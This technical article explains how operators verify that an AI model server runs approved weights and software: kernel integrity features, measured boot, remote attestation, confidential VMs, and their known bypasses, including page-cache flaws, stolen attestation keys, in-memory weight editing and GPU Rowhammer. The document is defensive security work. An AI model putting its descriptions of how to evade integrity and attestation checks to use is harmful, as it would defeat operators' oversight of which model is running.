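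The Extended Verification Module (EVM) protects a file's attributes, including its owner, permissions, security labels and IMA signature. It can use a keyed hash computed on the machine, which protects only against changes made while the system is off, or a signature, which also protects the attributes while the system is running.

The developers of Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE), a newer kernel feature, compared IMA and EVM with dm-verity and chose dm-verity for their first system. The Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* page for developers gives several reasons, including that a compromised disk could supply the approved bytes while IMA hashes a file and different bytes when the program needs them later. This is a practical concern for a 140 GB file on a machine with less memory, because the kernel has to fetch much of the file twice. With dm-verity, the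 kernel checks the data both times.

### Rules for code with IPE

IPE controls which code may run, based on properties such as the volume the code comes from. It became part of Linux in version 6.12. A short policy for the example server could be:

```
policy_name=Model_Server policy_version=1.0.0
DEFAULT action=ALLOW
DEFAULT op=EXECUTE action=DENY
op=EXECUTE dmverity_signature=TRUE action=ALLOW
```

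With this policy, a program can run only from a dm-verity volume whose root hash has a valid signature, so an intruder who downloads a modified serving program to `/tmp` can't start it.

IPE doesn't cover the weights, however. The Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* page for administrators lists operations for running programs and for loading kernel modules, firmware, replacement kernels, policies and certificates, but none for reading an ordinary data file. The developers' page explains that all executable code on a locked-down machine can come from a verified source, but that the machine also has to read logs and other changing files. A rule for data therefore needs some way to select which files to verify.

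Python, which much model-serving software uses, is also a problem because the kernel treats the interpreter as the program and a script as a text file that the interpreter reads. IPE can check a script only if the interpreter requests the check, and existing interpreters must be modified to do so. Some AI software also generates machine code while it runs. That code belongs to no file, so it fails the test in the policy above. An operator should therefore try the real serving program before enforcing such a rule.

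IPE accepts a new policy only if it has a trusted signature and rejects older versions, but the version it records resets to 0.0.0 at each reboot. Root can switch IPE to a permissive mode that only logs violations, unless another kernel policy prevents this. The switch creates an audit record, which is worth forwarding to another machine as an alert.

| Feature | What the kernel checks | When | Who sets the rule | Does it cover weights? |
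|---|---|---|---|---|
| dm-verity | Each block of a read-only volume | At every read from disk | Whoever supplies or signs the root hash | Yes, if they are on the volume |
| fs-verity | Each block of a chosen file | At every read from disk | Whoever turns it on; another program must compare the digest | Yes, if someone turns it on |
| IMA appraisal | A whole file, against a hash or signature | When a program first opens it | The kernel's builder, the boot options and a policy file | Yes, if a rule covers reads |
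| EVM | A file's attributes, including its IMA signature | Together with IMA | The same IMA rules, plus EVM's keys and settings | Only their attributes |
| IPE | The source of code | When code runs or the kernel loads it | The holder of a trusted policy-signing key | No |

### Azure Linux with OS Guard and its successor

Microsoft combined several of these features in Azure Linux with OS Guard, an operating system for container clusters in its cloud. Microsoft's *Towards better Code Integrity on Linux* describes the chain of checks. The firmware verifies a signed file that contains the kernel, its start-up programs and the root hash of the system volume. The kernel verifies that root hash before mounting the volume, and the container software verifies the signatures of containers.

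Weston and Huruli (2025), in *Azure Linux with OS Guard*, wrote that IPE ensures that only trusted programs run, even inside containers. IPE enforced its policy in the community image they released. But in the preview that customers could use on Azure's Kubernetes service, Microsoft ran IPE in audit mode, so it recorded violations without blocking them. SELinux, a kernel feature that restricts even root's programs according to labels, also only logged violations in the preview. The preview did enforce the dm-verity check on `/usr`.

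Microsoft ends support for OS Guard on its Kubernetes service on 10 December 2026 and removes the remaining images on 10 March 2027. It directs customers to Azure Container Linux, which is derived from Flatcar. Azure Container Linux also protects `/usr` with dm-verity and a signed root hash, requires Secure Boot, supports NVIDIA GPUs and, according to Microsoft, enforces SELinux rules by default. Microsoft had said it would add IPE to the new system before retiring OS Guard, but the overview announcing the retirement dates doesn't list IPE among the system's protections.

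Neither system's check on `/usr` covers a model on a data disk. But OS Guard also validates container layers against signed dm-verity hashes, so an operator could in principle bring the weights under the kernel's check by packaging them in a container image.

### What root can still do

An attacker with root access can't change a block on a dm-verity volume without causing read errors, but can mount a different volume in its place or start the server with a different model path. The attacker can also try to change the kernel that does the checking by loading a module (code that becomes part of the running kernel) or booting another kernel. Several protections limit these options.

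| Protection | What root can no longer do | What root can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory signatures on root hashes | Create a dm-verity volume from altered weights | Use an older signed volume, or ordinary storage without dm-verity |
| Kernel lockdown | Load an unsigned module, switch to an unsigned kernel, or write to kernel memory through special files | Exploit a flaw in the kernel; change the service definition |
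| Secure Boot | Restart the machine with an unsigned boot loader or kernel | Boot an older signed kernel with a known flaw; change any boot options the signature doesn't cover |
| IPE in enforcing mode | Run a program from an unapproved volume | Start the approved serving program with other weights |

Kernel lockdown may not be on by default, so administrators should check the current mode in `/sys/kernel/security/lockdown`. Linux man-pages' *kernel_lockdown(7)* states that lockdown switches on automatically when an ordinary PC or Arm server starts with Secure Boot. Gentoo Wiki's *Kernel Lockdown* states that Gentoo leaves it off by default and that other distributions may turn it on with Secure Boot. Lockdown also restricts eBPF, so anyone who uses an eBPF file monitor should test it with lockdown active.

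Even with all four protections, root can still point `model.service` at unapproved weights in a writable directory. IMA's `appraise_tcb` policy does not prevent this, because it applies only to files owned by root, and an attacker with root access can give the replacement file a different owner. A rule tied to the service account can also be bypassed, because root can run the server under another account.

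With SELinux, an operator could do better by allowing the serving program to read weights only from files with a particular label, and allowing only the installation process to assign that label. The restriction would also apply to root's other programs, provided that root can't load a new policy or turn enforcement off. Such a policy takes considerable work to write, and every routine task an administrator performs as root may need an exception.

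### Flaws in the page cache

Linux keeps recently read file data in a cache in spare memory, called the page cache, so that programs don't have to wait for the disk again. dm-verity and fs-verity check data as it enters this cache, and later reads can come from memory without another check. This is safe as long as nobody can alter the cached copy of a file they have no permission to change.

A flaw called Dirty Pipe broke that assumption in 2022 by letting ordinary accounts overwrite cached data from files they could read but not modify. Researchers found more flaws of this type in 2026. Im's *Copy Fail* (2026) describes one that lets any local user write four chosen bytes into the cached copy of any readable file. A 732-byte script used it to gain root on Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat's Linux and SUSE. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026)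 traces the flaw to Linux 4.14, released in 2017.

The security firm Theori disclosed the Copy Fail flaw on 29 April 2026. InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026) reports that Theori's AI tool needed about an hour of scanning to find the flaw, which had gone unnoticed for almost nine years. Eight days later, before patches were available, Hyunwoo Kim published Dirty Frag, which combines two similar flaws. The Hacker News (2026) reported that attackers were exploiting Copy Fail by then. NetApp Instaclustr's *Linux kernel vulnerabilities that allow a local user to gain root* describes another flaw, Fragnesia, whose fixes developers were still revising.

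Attackers mainly use these flaws to alter a cached system program and become root. On a model server, they can also use them to change the model without root. The service account must be able to read the weights, the tokenizer and the chat template, and Copy Fail lets an account change the cached copy of a file it can read. Each four-byte write can change two 16-bit weights, which would rarely matter, but an attacker can repeat the write. The small text files are a more worrying target because changing one number in the tokenizer's table is enough to do harm.

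The altered copy affects the model only if the serving program reads it. A program that has already loaded the whole model into GPU memory will read the altered data at its next restart, if they are still cached. A program that runs the model directly from memory-mapped files could read them immediately. The change disappears when the machine reboots or when the kernel discards the cached data and reads the disk again.

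Altering only the cached copy of a file leaves the file on disk unchanged, so a scan of a disk snapshot finds nothing wrong, and a monitor that waits for write events may receive none. An ordinary scan on the server is more likely to detect the change, because it reads the altered copy from the cache. An operator can also clear the cache before each start of `model.service`, or use a loader that bypasses it with direct I/O, so that dm-verity checks the data again. Direct I/O doesn't help with fs-verity, because the kernel falls back to cached reads for those files.

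A read-only operating system didn't prevent Copy Fail. An advisory for Talos, GitLab's *GHSA-m38g-vww2-mvgx* (2026), warns that someone who can start an ordinary container could take over the whole machine. *Exploit Fail*, by Talos's maker Sidero Labs, argues that the system's default settings reduce the practical impact, and points out that Talos has no Python interpreter to run the published script. The missing interpreter stops that script, but a container can include its own interpreter or a compiled program. Sidero Labs tells users to upgrade to version 1.12.7 or 1.13.0, which contain fixed kernels.

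Microsoft's *Azure Linux with OS Guard on AKS* acknowledges that dm-verity and IPE assume a trustworthy kernel, and relies on start-up checks to justify that assumption. Those checks can confirm that a machine started a kernel Microsoft signed, but a signed kernel from before the patches still contains Copy Fail. The operator has to install the repaired kernel, restart the machine and stop accepting the old one.

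## Measured boot and remote attestation

An operator who installs a repaired kernel also needs to know that the server is running it. A modified kernel can return false information to any program on the server, so a check that runs there isn't enough. With remote attestation, hardware that root can't rewrite signs a record of the software that the server started, and a verifier on another machine compares the record with the expected one.

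### Secure Boot

Secure Boot is a firmware feature that blocks unapproved software at start-up. The firmware holds a list of trusted public keys and uses them to check the signature of the boot loader, the small program that loads the operating system, before running it. The boot loader then checks the kernel in the same way. Start-up stops if either signature is missing or invalid.

Secure Boot accepts any program signed with a trusted key, including an old kernel with a known flaw, until someone adds that kernel to the list of revoked software. Anyone who can change the firmware settings can also turn Secure Boot off. It gives outsiders no evidence of what happened at boot, so a customer of the example server can't tell whether it was on or which signed kernel passed the check.

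### A record that later software can't erase

Measured boot records each program and lets it run. It uses the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most servers, which has its own keys and a set of registers. Each stage of start-up computes the digest of the next stage and sends it to the TPM before starting that stage. The TPM then updates a register:

`new = H(old || measurement)`

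Here `H` is a hash function such as SHA-256, and `||` joins two values end to end. Suppose the register starts at 0, the boot loader's digest is *b* and the approved kernel's digest is *k*. The register changes to H(0 || *b*) and then to R = H(H(0 || *b*) || *k*).

If an attacker installs a kernel with a different digest, the boot loader sends that digest to the TPM before the kernel runs, and the register ends at a different value, R′. The attacker's kernel can add further measurements, but it can't set the register directly or undo an earlier step. To restore R, it would need a measurement *x* for which H(R′ || *x*) = R, and finding one is as impractical as matching any other digest. Restarting the machine clears the register, but the firmware then measures everything again.

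This reasoning assumes that the first code to run, which is part of the firmware, records measurements correctly. Nothing measures that code before it runs, so an attacker who can change it can send the TPM the approved boot loader's digest and start a different boot loader.

*Verifying Your Deployment*, by the AI company Cohere, describes how separate registers cover separate parts of the system in the AMD-based version of the company's encrypted model service. Register 4 records the boot chain and kernel, register 5 the disk's partition table, and register 9 the kernel's start-up options and initial file system. The start-up options contain the dm-verity root hash of the system volume, so register 9 also commits to every file on that volume.

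A changed register doesn't show which component changed, so the machine also keeps an event log, which lists every measurement in order with a short description of each.

### Recording files after start-up

The kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can block unsigned files, and it can also extend this record to files that programs open later. *Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues, 2025) describes this part of IMA as a log of digests for programs, libraries and configuration files. IMA also adds each digest to a TPM register, so root can't delete a log entry without detection.

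IMA's standard measurement rules cover data files only when root reads them. On the example server the service account reads the weights, so the operator has to add a rule for them. If an attacker with root then points `model.service` at other weights, the kernel has to hash the whole file, as with IMA's blocking feature, and IMA records the digest before the serving program receives any data. The entry remains until the machine restarts, even if the attacker restores the approved file ten seconds later. A file scan every 12 hours would almost certainly miss that swap.

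IMA can miss changes if an attacker exploits a flaw in the running kernel to stop it from adding log entries, though earlier entries remain. Galanou and colleagues also point out that IMA applies one set of rules to the whole system. If several customers share a machine, the log mixes entries for their files, and some customers may not want others to see theirs.

### The signed quote

The verifier needs a trustworthy copy of the registers, which it gets as follows:

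1. The verifier sends the server a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The TPM signs the nonce together with the current register values. The result is a quote, and the signing key never leaves the chip.
3. The server returns the quote with the event log and IMA's log.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce. This rules out a forged quote or a recording of an old one.
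5. It recomputes the registers from the logs. If an attacker has removed or altered a digest, the result doesn't match the quote.
6. It compares the digests with its reference values, the measurements it expects from approved software.

An attacker with root access can refuse to answer, but false logs fail at step 5 and an unapproved kernel fails at step 6. The attacker could also pass the nonce to a second, correctly configured server and return that server's quote. To prevent this, the verifier needs to know which TPM key belongs to which machine.

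Unmitigated Risk (2026), a security practitioner's blog, warns that the log's descriptions are not part of the hash. An attacker can relabel an entry without affecting the quote, so a verifier should base its decision on the digests.

Keylime is free software that automates this procedure for many machines. An agent on each server supplies quotes to a central verifier, which keeps requesting new ones because a quote describes the machine's state only at the moment the TPM signed it.

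### Raising an alarm or withholding a key

Used in this way, Keylime detects a replacement, but the server keeps answering from the wrong model until a person or a script disconnects it. Operators can prevent the replacement from working at all by making the service depend on a secret that only an approved machine receives.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) applies this to encrypted weights. A separate key service holds the decryption key. The machine loading the model creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its signed attestation evidence. The key service checks the evidence and encrypts the decryption key with that public key, so no other machine can decrypt the reply. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes the same arrangement for companies that run a supplier's model on their own hardware.

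Withholding the decryption key for the weights protects well against theft but poorly against replacement. An attacker who wants the server to use a different model doesn't need the approved weights. They can start their own software and load unencrypted weights without contacting the key service.

Client traffic therefore has to depend on attestation too. The machine generates a key pair at start-up and puts the public key, or a digest of it, in the signed report. The client checks the report and encrypts its request to that key. A machine running unapproved software can't produce an acceptable report for its own key, so it can't read the request. zkSecurity (2025), which audited the attestation software dstack, explains that the key has to be inside the signed report because an attacker could otherwise present a genuine report alongside their own key.

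Cohere's client software does this check differently for AMD and Intel processors. With AMD processors, it sends a nonce and examines the evidence itself. With Intel processors, Intel's Trust Authority service examines the evidence and issues a signed token, valid for a few minutes, which the client checks. This leaves the client with less work, but the client also relies on Intel's service to examine the evidence correctly.

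### Keeping the host's administrators out

On an ordinary server, root can alter the running software straight after the server produces a good quote. A confidential virtual machine prevents the administrators of the physical machine, known as the host, from doing this. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software can't read, and it measures the virtual machine's first software itself. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP, and Intel's is called TDX. Root on the host can still switch the virtual machine off or cut its network connection, but can't inspect or edit its memory in the usual ways.

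The virtual machine has its own root account, so operators also remove the means of logging in. dstack, which Phala Network develops, has a production image without shells, remote login servers or login prompts. Its development image includes them. Because the two images have different measurements, a client that accepts only the production measurement will reject a machine on which someone could log in. To change the model, an administrator has to build and start a new image, which also changes the measurement.

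Developers can easily leave a way into a system by mistake. zkSecurity found that dstack's production image included QEMU's guest agent, a program through which a host can send management commands to a virtual machine. It also found that the firmware build trusted the host's virtual machine manager, which dstack's design treats as untrusted. Phala addressed the findings in version 0.5.3 of the image.

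The protection also has to extend to the GPU. NVIDIA's H100 and newer data-centre chips have a confidential mode in which the processor and GPU encrypt the data they exchange. Each Tinfoil virtual machine checks a signed report from its GPU during start-up and doesn't start if the check fails.

Many cloud machines have a virtual TPM, which is software rather than a chip. If it runs in the host's control software, whoever controls the host also controls the measurements. Cohere's service on Microsoft's cloud uses a virtual TPM inside the confidential virtual machine, and AMD's hardware report covers the firmware that runs this TPM. A verifier has to check both AMD's report and the virtual TPM's report.

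### From a model file to a client's check

The processor's launch measurement doesn't normally include the model weights, which the serving program reads from disk later. According to Galanou and colleagues, the measurement usually covers only the virtual firmware, though measured direct boot adds the kernel, the initial file system and the kernel's start-up options (its command line). If attestation covered only the launch state, a host administrator could attach a disk with a different model without changing the report.

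Tinfoil solved this in February 2026 with Modelwrap, its tool for packaging weights. The launch measurement covers both a commitment to the weights and the software that enforces it. The current version works in eight steps, beginning with the release of a model:

1. Modelwrap packs the model into a read-only volume and computes its dm-verity root hash.
2. Tinfoil writes this root hash into a configuration file in a public code repository, along with the versions of the virtual machine and the serving software.
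3. An automated job on the code-hosting site GitHub calculates the measurement that the finished machine should produce, signs it and publishes it in Sigstore's public log.
4. When the machine starts, the processor measures the firmware, the kernel, the initial file system and the command line. The command line contains the digest of the configuration file.
5. The start-up software compares the configuration file on disk with that digest.
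6. It mounts the weights using the root hash in the configuration file, and from then on the kernel rejects any block that doesn't match.
7. The client checks the hardware report against AMD's root certificate and compares the measurement with the entry in the public log.
8. The client confirms that the key securing its connection is the one in the report, and only then sends a request.

The February version put the weights' root hash directly on the command line. Replacing it with the configuration file's digest makes the same measurement also commit to the serving software.

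If a host administrator attaches a disk with another model, the root hash doesn't match and the serving program gets read errors. If the administrator edits the configuration file to match the new disk, start-up fails at step 5. If they also change the digest on the command line, the machine starts, but its measurement no longer matches the log and the client refuses to connect. Tinfoil itself can publish a release with a different model, which would pass every check but leave a public entry.

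A client could rebuild the image and calculate the measurement independently. Tinfoil considers this suitable for an occasional audit but too slow for every connection. Clients therefore normally rely on GitHub to build the image honestly and on Sigstore to record the result.

Customers of Tinfoil's shared service reach the models through a router, which runs in its own confidential virtual machine. The client verifies the router, and the router verifies the machine with the model. The router's program contains the list that assigns each model name to a repository, so Tinfoil can't change an assignment without changing the router's measurement. But the router accepts the repository's latest release, which may contain new weights. A customer who tested one exact version should read the router's list of verified releases over the verified connection and check that the version matches. Each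 answer also identifies the machine that produced it.

Tinfoil also offers customers writable encrypted volumes. The host can't read these volumes, but it can restore an older copy of the disk without detection. The launch measurement doesn't cover the volumes' contents either, so Modelwrap's guarantee doesn't apply to a model stored on one.

### Confer, Private Cloud Compute and OpenPcc

Other services use the same hardware features mainly to keep users' conversations private. According to Unmitigated Risk, Confer, an AI service from Signal's founder Moxie Marlinspike, processes conversations entirely inside protected hardware and uses remote attestation to show this to users. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple publishes every production build in a public log, and its devices communicate only with servers whose measurements match an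 entry. Researchers can run the software in a virtual test environment that Apple provides.

*OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open alternative, objects that Apple makes the hardware, runs the service and vouches for both, so an insider or a flaw at Apple could undermine the whole chain. Outsiders can inspect Apple's published builds but can't rebuild them from source. The OpenPcc system runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs that anyone can buy, so the companies that vouch for the hardware don't run the service.

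The researchers measured the overhead on one server with an H100 and a model of 8 billion parameters. A new attestation took about 2 seconds, or roughly 10 milliseconds per request when spread over 200 requests. Compared with the unprotected service, the median delay before the first word of an answer rose by 6.73%, and the speed of the rest fell by a median of 3.78%. For the shortest single prompt, the delay rose by 28.9%. This overhead looks acceptable for most services, though a model spread over many GPUs could behave differently.

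A client can learn less about the model from OpenPcc's evidence than from Modelwrap's. The paper describes measurements of the firmware, kernel and application code. Unless the weights are inside the measured image or tied to it by a root hash, a client can confirm that the approved program handled its request, but not which weights the program loaded.

The paper's security argument relies on the client comparing the kernel and application with published values, but on the processor side, the paper lists only the firmware's measurement among the checks made by the prototype's client. Intel's system records the kernel and its options in separate registers, so a client that ignored those registers would accept an altered kernel.

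### Missing reference values

A verifier needs a known good value to compare each measurement against. The blog Unmitigated Risk reports that no public database of approved TPM measurements exists, mainly because there are so many combinations of components. In its example, one server type with 3 firmware versions, 2 boot loaders, 4 kernels and 3 initial file systems has 72 valid combinations, and five such server types have 360. Some machines also load the same components in a different order from one boot to the next, which changes the register value.

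Checking the event log entry by entry avoids most of this growth, because the 72 combinations are made from only 3 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 12 approved digests. The large cloud attestation services check logs this way, and Unmitigated Risk quotes Keylime's warning that comparing whole registers is "only useful when the boot chain does not change often".

The operator still has to find the 12 digests. Standards exist for publishing them, but most server firmware makers don't publish theirs. Some firmware entries contain only a memory address and a size, and others use formats the manufacturer keeps secret. Organisations therefore record measurements from a machine they believe is good. If an attacker has already altered that machine, the reference values will include the alteration, as can also happen with a monitoring baseline. In an IDC survey that the blog cites, 84% of IT leaders named validating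 attestation as their main difficulty with confidential computing.

A confidential virtual machine makes the task easier because its owner chooses the firmware, kernel and start-up options together, so each release can have a single expected measurement. NVIDIA publishes signed reference values for its GPU firmware and drivers, and Cohere's service checks them.

A matching measurement may prove little if the software's supplier provides both the program and its reference value. Reproducible builds guard against a dishonest supplier publishing the measurement of a malicious program, a risk described in *Reproducible builds for confidential computing*, slides from a FOSDEM talk by Malte Poll and Paul Meyer.

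### What the measurements leave out

Galanou and colleagues list many changes that can follow a correct start without altering the launch measurement. Setup tools install software, administrators load new security rules, and a container platform may add a container next to the approved one.

dstack closes part of this gap with a register that software can extend after the kernel starts. Before it requests any keys, it records the digest of the file that describes the application's containers. Galanou and colleagues propose a broader system, in which small programs inside the kernel record the events that each customer has asked about. Both methods need measured software inside the virtual machine to do the recording, so an attacker who takes over that software's kernel can suppress later entries.

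The attestation report also omits anything outside the measured machine. If a separate web application adds the system prompt before forwarding a request to the model server, the server's report can't show that someone edited the prompt. A customer who wants to verify the whole product needs evidence for the web application too.

### Errors by verifiers and their owners

An attestation report has no effect unless the recipient refuses to continue when it is wrong. Cohere's client software refuses automatically. Its web page shows a green shield beside each protected model, but Cohere warns users not to treat the shield as proof, because it is not tied to the connection that carries their requests. A developer who calls an attested service through an ordinary web library may skip the checks and still get normal-looking answers.

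The program that checks the evidence can contain mistakes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a key service that validates signatures incorrectly, which would let an attacker substitute a malicious image and still receive the key. They also warn that anyone who can edit the key service's rules can authorise another machine. In the report's example, an attacker with the administrator account of the model owner's cloud could do this with one edit.

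Old approvals are a more ordinary problem. When an organisation retires an image because of a security flaw, the image's signature and measurement remain genuine. Unless the organisation removes the measurement from the approved list, an attacker can start the old image, exploit the flaw and obtain the keys.

The launch measurement can be correct even when a flaw in the processor makes the program misbehave. Unmitigated Risk lists StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors disclosed in January 2026, which lets someone who controls the host interfere with a program inside a confidential virtual machine. An earlier weakness in AMD's signature checks, CVE-2024-56161, let attackers load malicious microcode, the low-level instructions that control the processor. Cohere's rules for AMD machines set minimum firmware and microcode versions, so its client can refuse processors that lack the required updates.

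### Management controllers

Secure Boot depends on settings that the server's management controller may be able to change. NVIDIA's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in controller firmware that many data centres use, and wrote nine working exploits for them. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the researchers moved from the controller to the server.

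In one test, the team used the management controller's remote screen and keyboard to change the boot loader's options and reach a command line on the server without a password. Secure Boot was off on that machine. NVIDIA states that the team also found, and confirmed by testing, that the controller could disable Secure Boot through an interface that writes to the chip storing the server's firmware settings. The attacker needs control of the management controller but no account on the server's operating system.

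Measured boot would normally reveal that an attacker had turned off Secure Boot, because the firmware records whether it is on. That record is less reliable if the attacker can rewrite the first firmware code to run as well as the firmware's settings, unless the processor verifies that code before running it. A confidential virtual machine depends less on the host's firmware, since the processor measures the virtual machine's firmware separately.

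American Megatrends, which makes the controller firmware, has patched the flaws and coordinated fixes with its customers, but server owners still have to install the fixes. NVIDIA also advises keeping controllers on an isolated network and logging changes to their firmware and settings.

### Physical attacks on the signing keys

Attestation fails completely if an attacker obtains the key that signs the reports. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes obtaining this key on Intel servers with a device built from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The device was placed between a memory module and the processor, where it could observe data on current DDR5 memory.

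Intel's method of encrypting the data is deterministic, so writing the same data to the same address gives the same encrypted result. The researchers learned which encrypted values correspond to which known data, which let them follow a signing operation and work out the secret key. They needed physical access and control of the host's operating system. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes.

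The key came from a machine that Intel's system rated fully up to date. With the key, the researchers could sign a report containing any measurement on a computer with no protection. They also presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, and ran a language-model application outside the protected environment, and it still passed both checks. A dishonest host could use this method to serve any model while reporting the approved model's measurement.

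The result for AMD was narrower. Chuang and colleagues report the theft of a signing key that a program was using inside a confidential virtual machine. The stolen key could let an attacker impersonate the program, but it isn't the master key behind AMD's reports. Unmitigated Risk instead writes that the attack extracted attestation keys from both companies' systems.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the research extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and its Xeon 6 processors, and repeats that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption on existing processors, so the researchers expect the attack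 to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

This matters a great deal to a customer who wants proof that the owner of the hardware can't cheat, but little to an operator whose attacker has stolen an administrator's password from another country. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now try to verify that a processor is in a secure data centre, or accept only individual processors from an approved list. Their customers still have to trust the people who can open the server.

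## Changes to a model in memory, and tests of its outputs

A server can start approved software, read approved files and still give answers from an altered model. Remote attestation and the kernel's disk checks do not cover the model once the serving program has loaded it into memory. The weights, adapters and system prompt are then in the server's main memory and GPU memory, where the serving program, root, the GPU driver and some attached devices can change them.

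A change to a model in memory doesn't alter any file, so a file monitor can't detect it. Restarting the service reloads the weights from disk, which removes the change but also destroys the evidence of it. An operator who suspects tampering should therefore save a copy of the memory before restarting.

### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

On 29 October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published a report on attacks of this kind. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), the company's announcement, describes the demonstration as a partnership with NVIDIA. The report calls the problem an "integrity gap" between the files an operator loaded and the state that produces the answers (quoted in International Business Times, *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure*, 2026).

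The researchers remotely altered a running model's weights. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), one altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another told a patient with chest pain who needed immediate care to stay at home. Eclypsium says such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing.

The attack has demanding preconditions. *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) explains that the attacker must control either the server's management controller or its data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, and that protective settings must be off. An attacker who controls the DPU can then read and change code and data in the machine's memory. NVIDIA earlier found 18 flaws in widely used controller firmware, so it is realistic that an attacker could take control of the management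 controller.

Eclypsium used an NVIDIA platform but says the attack would also work on other hardware. Two independent hardware-security experts reviewed the findings at CNN's request and considered them credible. An NVIDIA spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them. Eclypsium's and NVIDIA's positions are compatible, because the demonstration only worked with protections off.

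The main defence is to turn those protections on and confirm that they stay on. The usual protection is the IOMMU, a hardware component that limits which parts of main memory each device can reach. Eclypsium cautions that how well such controls work depends on how they are configured. Operators should also restrict who can log in to the DPU and the management controller, and keep their firmware up to date.

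Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a platform that checks the integrity of GPUs, AI servers and management controllers. In December 2025 it announced that it had joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups. Its two examples show that a targeted edit is possible, but not how reliably an attacker could steer a much larger model or what else would change in the model's answers.

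An attacker may not need the DPU. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target. Geller also quotes the report's warning that a small change in memory could make a model that writes software weaken the checks on security certificates or choose an unsafe library. Users would find that harder to spot than bad medical advice.

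### Edits from inside the serving program

The serving program needs write access to GPU memory to load the model, so any code that runs inside the program can change the weights, even without root access.

*Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) demonstrated a change to a model in memory, using a small language model and a malicious Python library. The serving program imported the library. When the program later switched the model to evaluation mode, the setting for answering questions, the library altered one table of weights in a middle layer. The model's answer to the same question then changed in meaning, although the file on disk stayed the same. The edit used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a published technique that changes a model's output about one subject with a small correction to one table.

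The attacker has to get code into the program, and a compromised software package is one way to do that. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models, and in April they compromised the training package Lightning. Both altered packages stole passwords and keys. An attacker with the same access could have edited a model instead.

On the example server, a fixed system image would keep out a malicious package installed later, but not one that was already in the image when the operator approved it. Every digest, signature and attestation report would then be correct, because they would all match the approved image, which contains the malicious package.

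### Faults in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. Rowhammer is a flaw that lets a program flip bits in one row of cells by rapidly accessing neighbouring rows, which disturbs the charge. The program never writes to the affected row, so ordinary access rules don't prevent the change.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such bit flips on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. The attacker needed only an ordinary account that could run programs on the same GPU as the victim, but the card's error correction (ECC), which repairs single flipped bits, had to be off.

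The researchers tested five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Flipping a single bit in one of them, ResNet50, reduced its accuracy from 80% to 0.02%. The most damaging flips were in the highest bit of a weight's exponent, the part of the number that sets its scale. Changing that bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Flips in the less important bits had almost no effect.

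These figures are the worst results from 50 attempts on each model, which took about half an hour per model. Eight attempts were enough to cause an average relative loss of over 99%. This damage is more like sabotage than replacement, though, and users would soon notice a model that gets every answer wrong.

Later attacks are more useful to someone who wants to replace a model, because they give an ordinary user account control of the whole machine. Three research teams published such attacks: GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge. Error-correcting code (ECC) stopped all three. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then gained root access to a machine with ECC enabled on its A6000 GPU. The table uses their comparison.

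| Attack | Bit flips per GB on an A6000, ECC off | Works with ECC on? | Works with the IOMMU on? | Demonstrated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | No | Not relevant | Ruined image classifiers |
| GeForge | 18 | No | No | Control of the host |
| GPUBreach | 45 | No | Yes | Control of the host |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | No | No | Control of the host |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Yes | Yes | Root on the host; GPU crashes |

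ECC on these cards can correct one flipped bit in a group of 16 bytes and detect two. If three flip, it may "correct" the data to a wrong value without reporting an error. After ECC detected two flips, the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds, long enough for the attacker to use the corrupted data. GPUThor also caused about one GPU crash per hour on the A6000, and recovery in a cloud can take up to 20 minutes.

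The known attacks affect workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. GPUThor affects the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. In the GPUHammer tests, Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory, or on an RTX 3080 laptop GPU. They don't consider those chips immune, because different access patterns might cause flips and error correction inside the memory of newer data-centre GPUs can hide single flips.

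ECC is still worth turning on for the affected cards because it stops the earlier attacks, though it slows machine-learning programs by 3–10% and reduces usable memory by about 6.5%. Turning on the IOMMU is just as worthwhile. Firmware settings leave it off by default, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). The GPU also counts the errors it corrects, and a sudden rise in that count warrants an alert.

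The most effective precaution is not to share a GPU with strangers. On the example server, only the serving program uses the GPUs, and an attacker who controls it can already edit the weights directly. GPUThor would still help that attacker become root and make the replacement permanent. If several customers share a GPU, one of them could attack without first breaking into the serving program.

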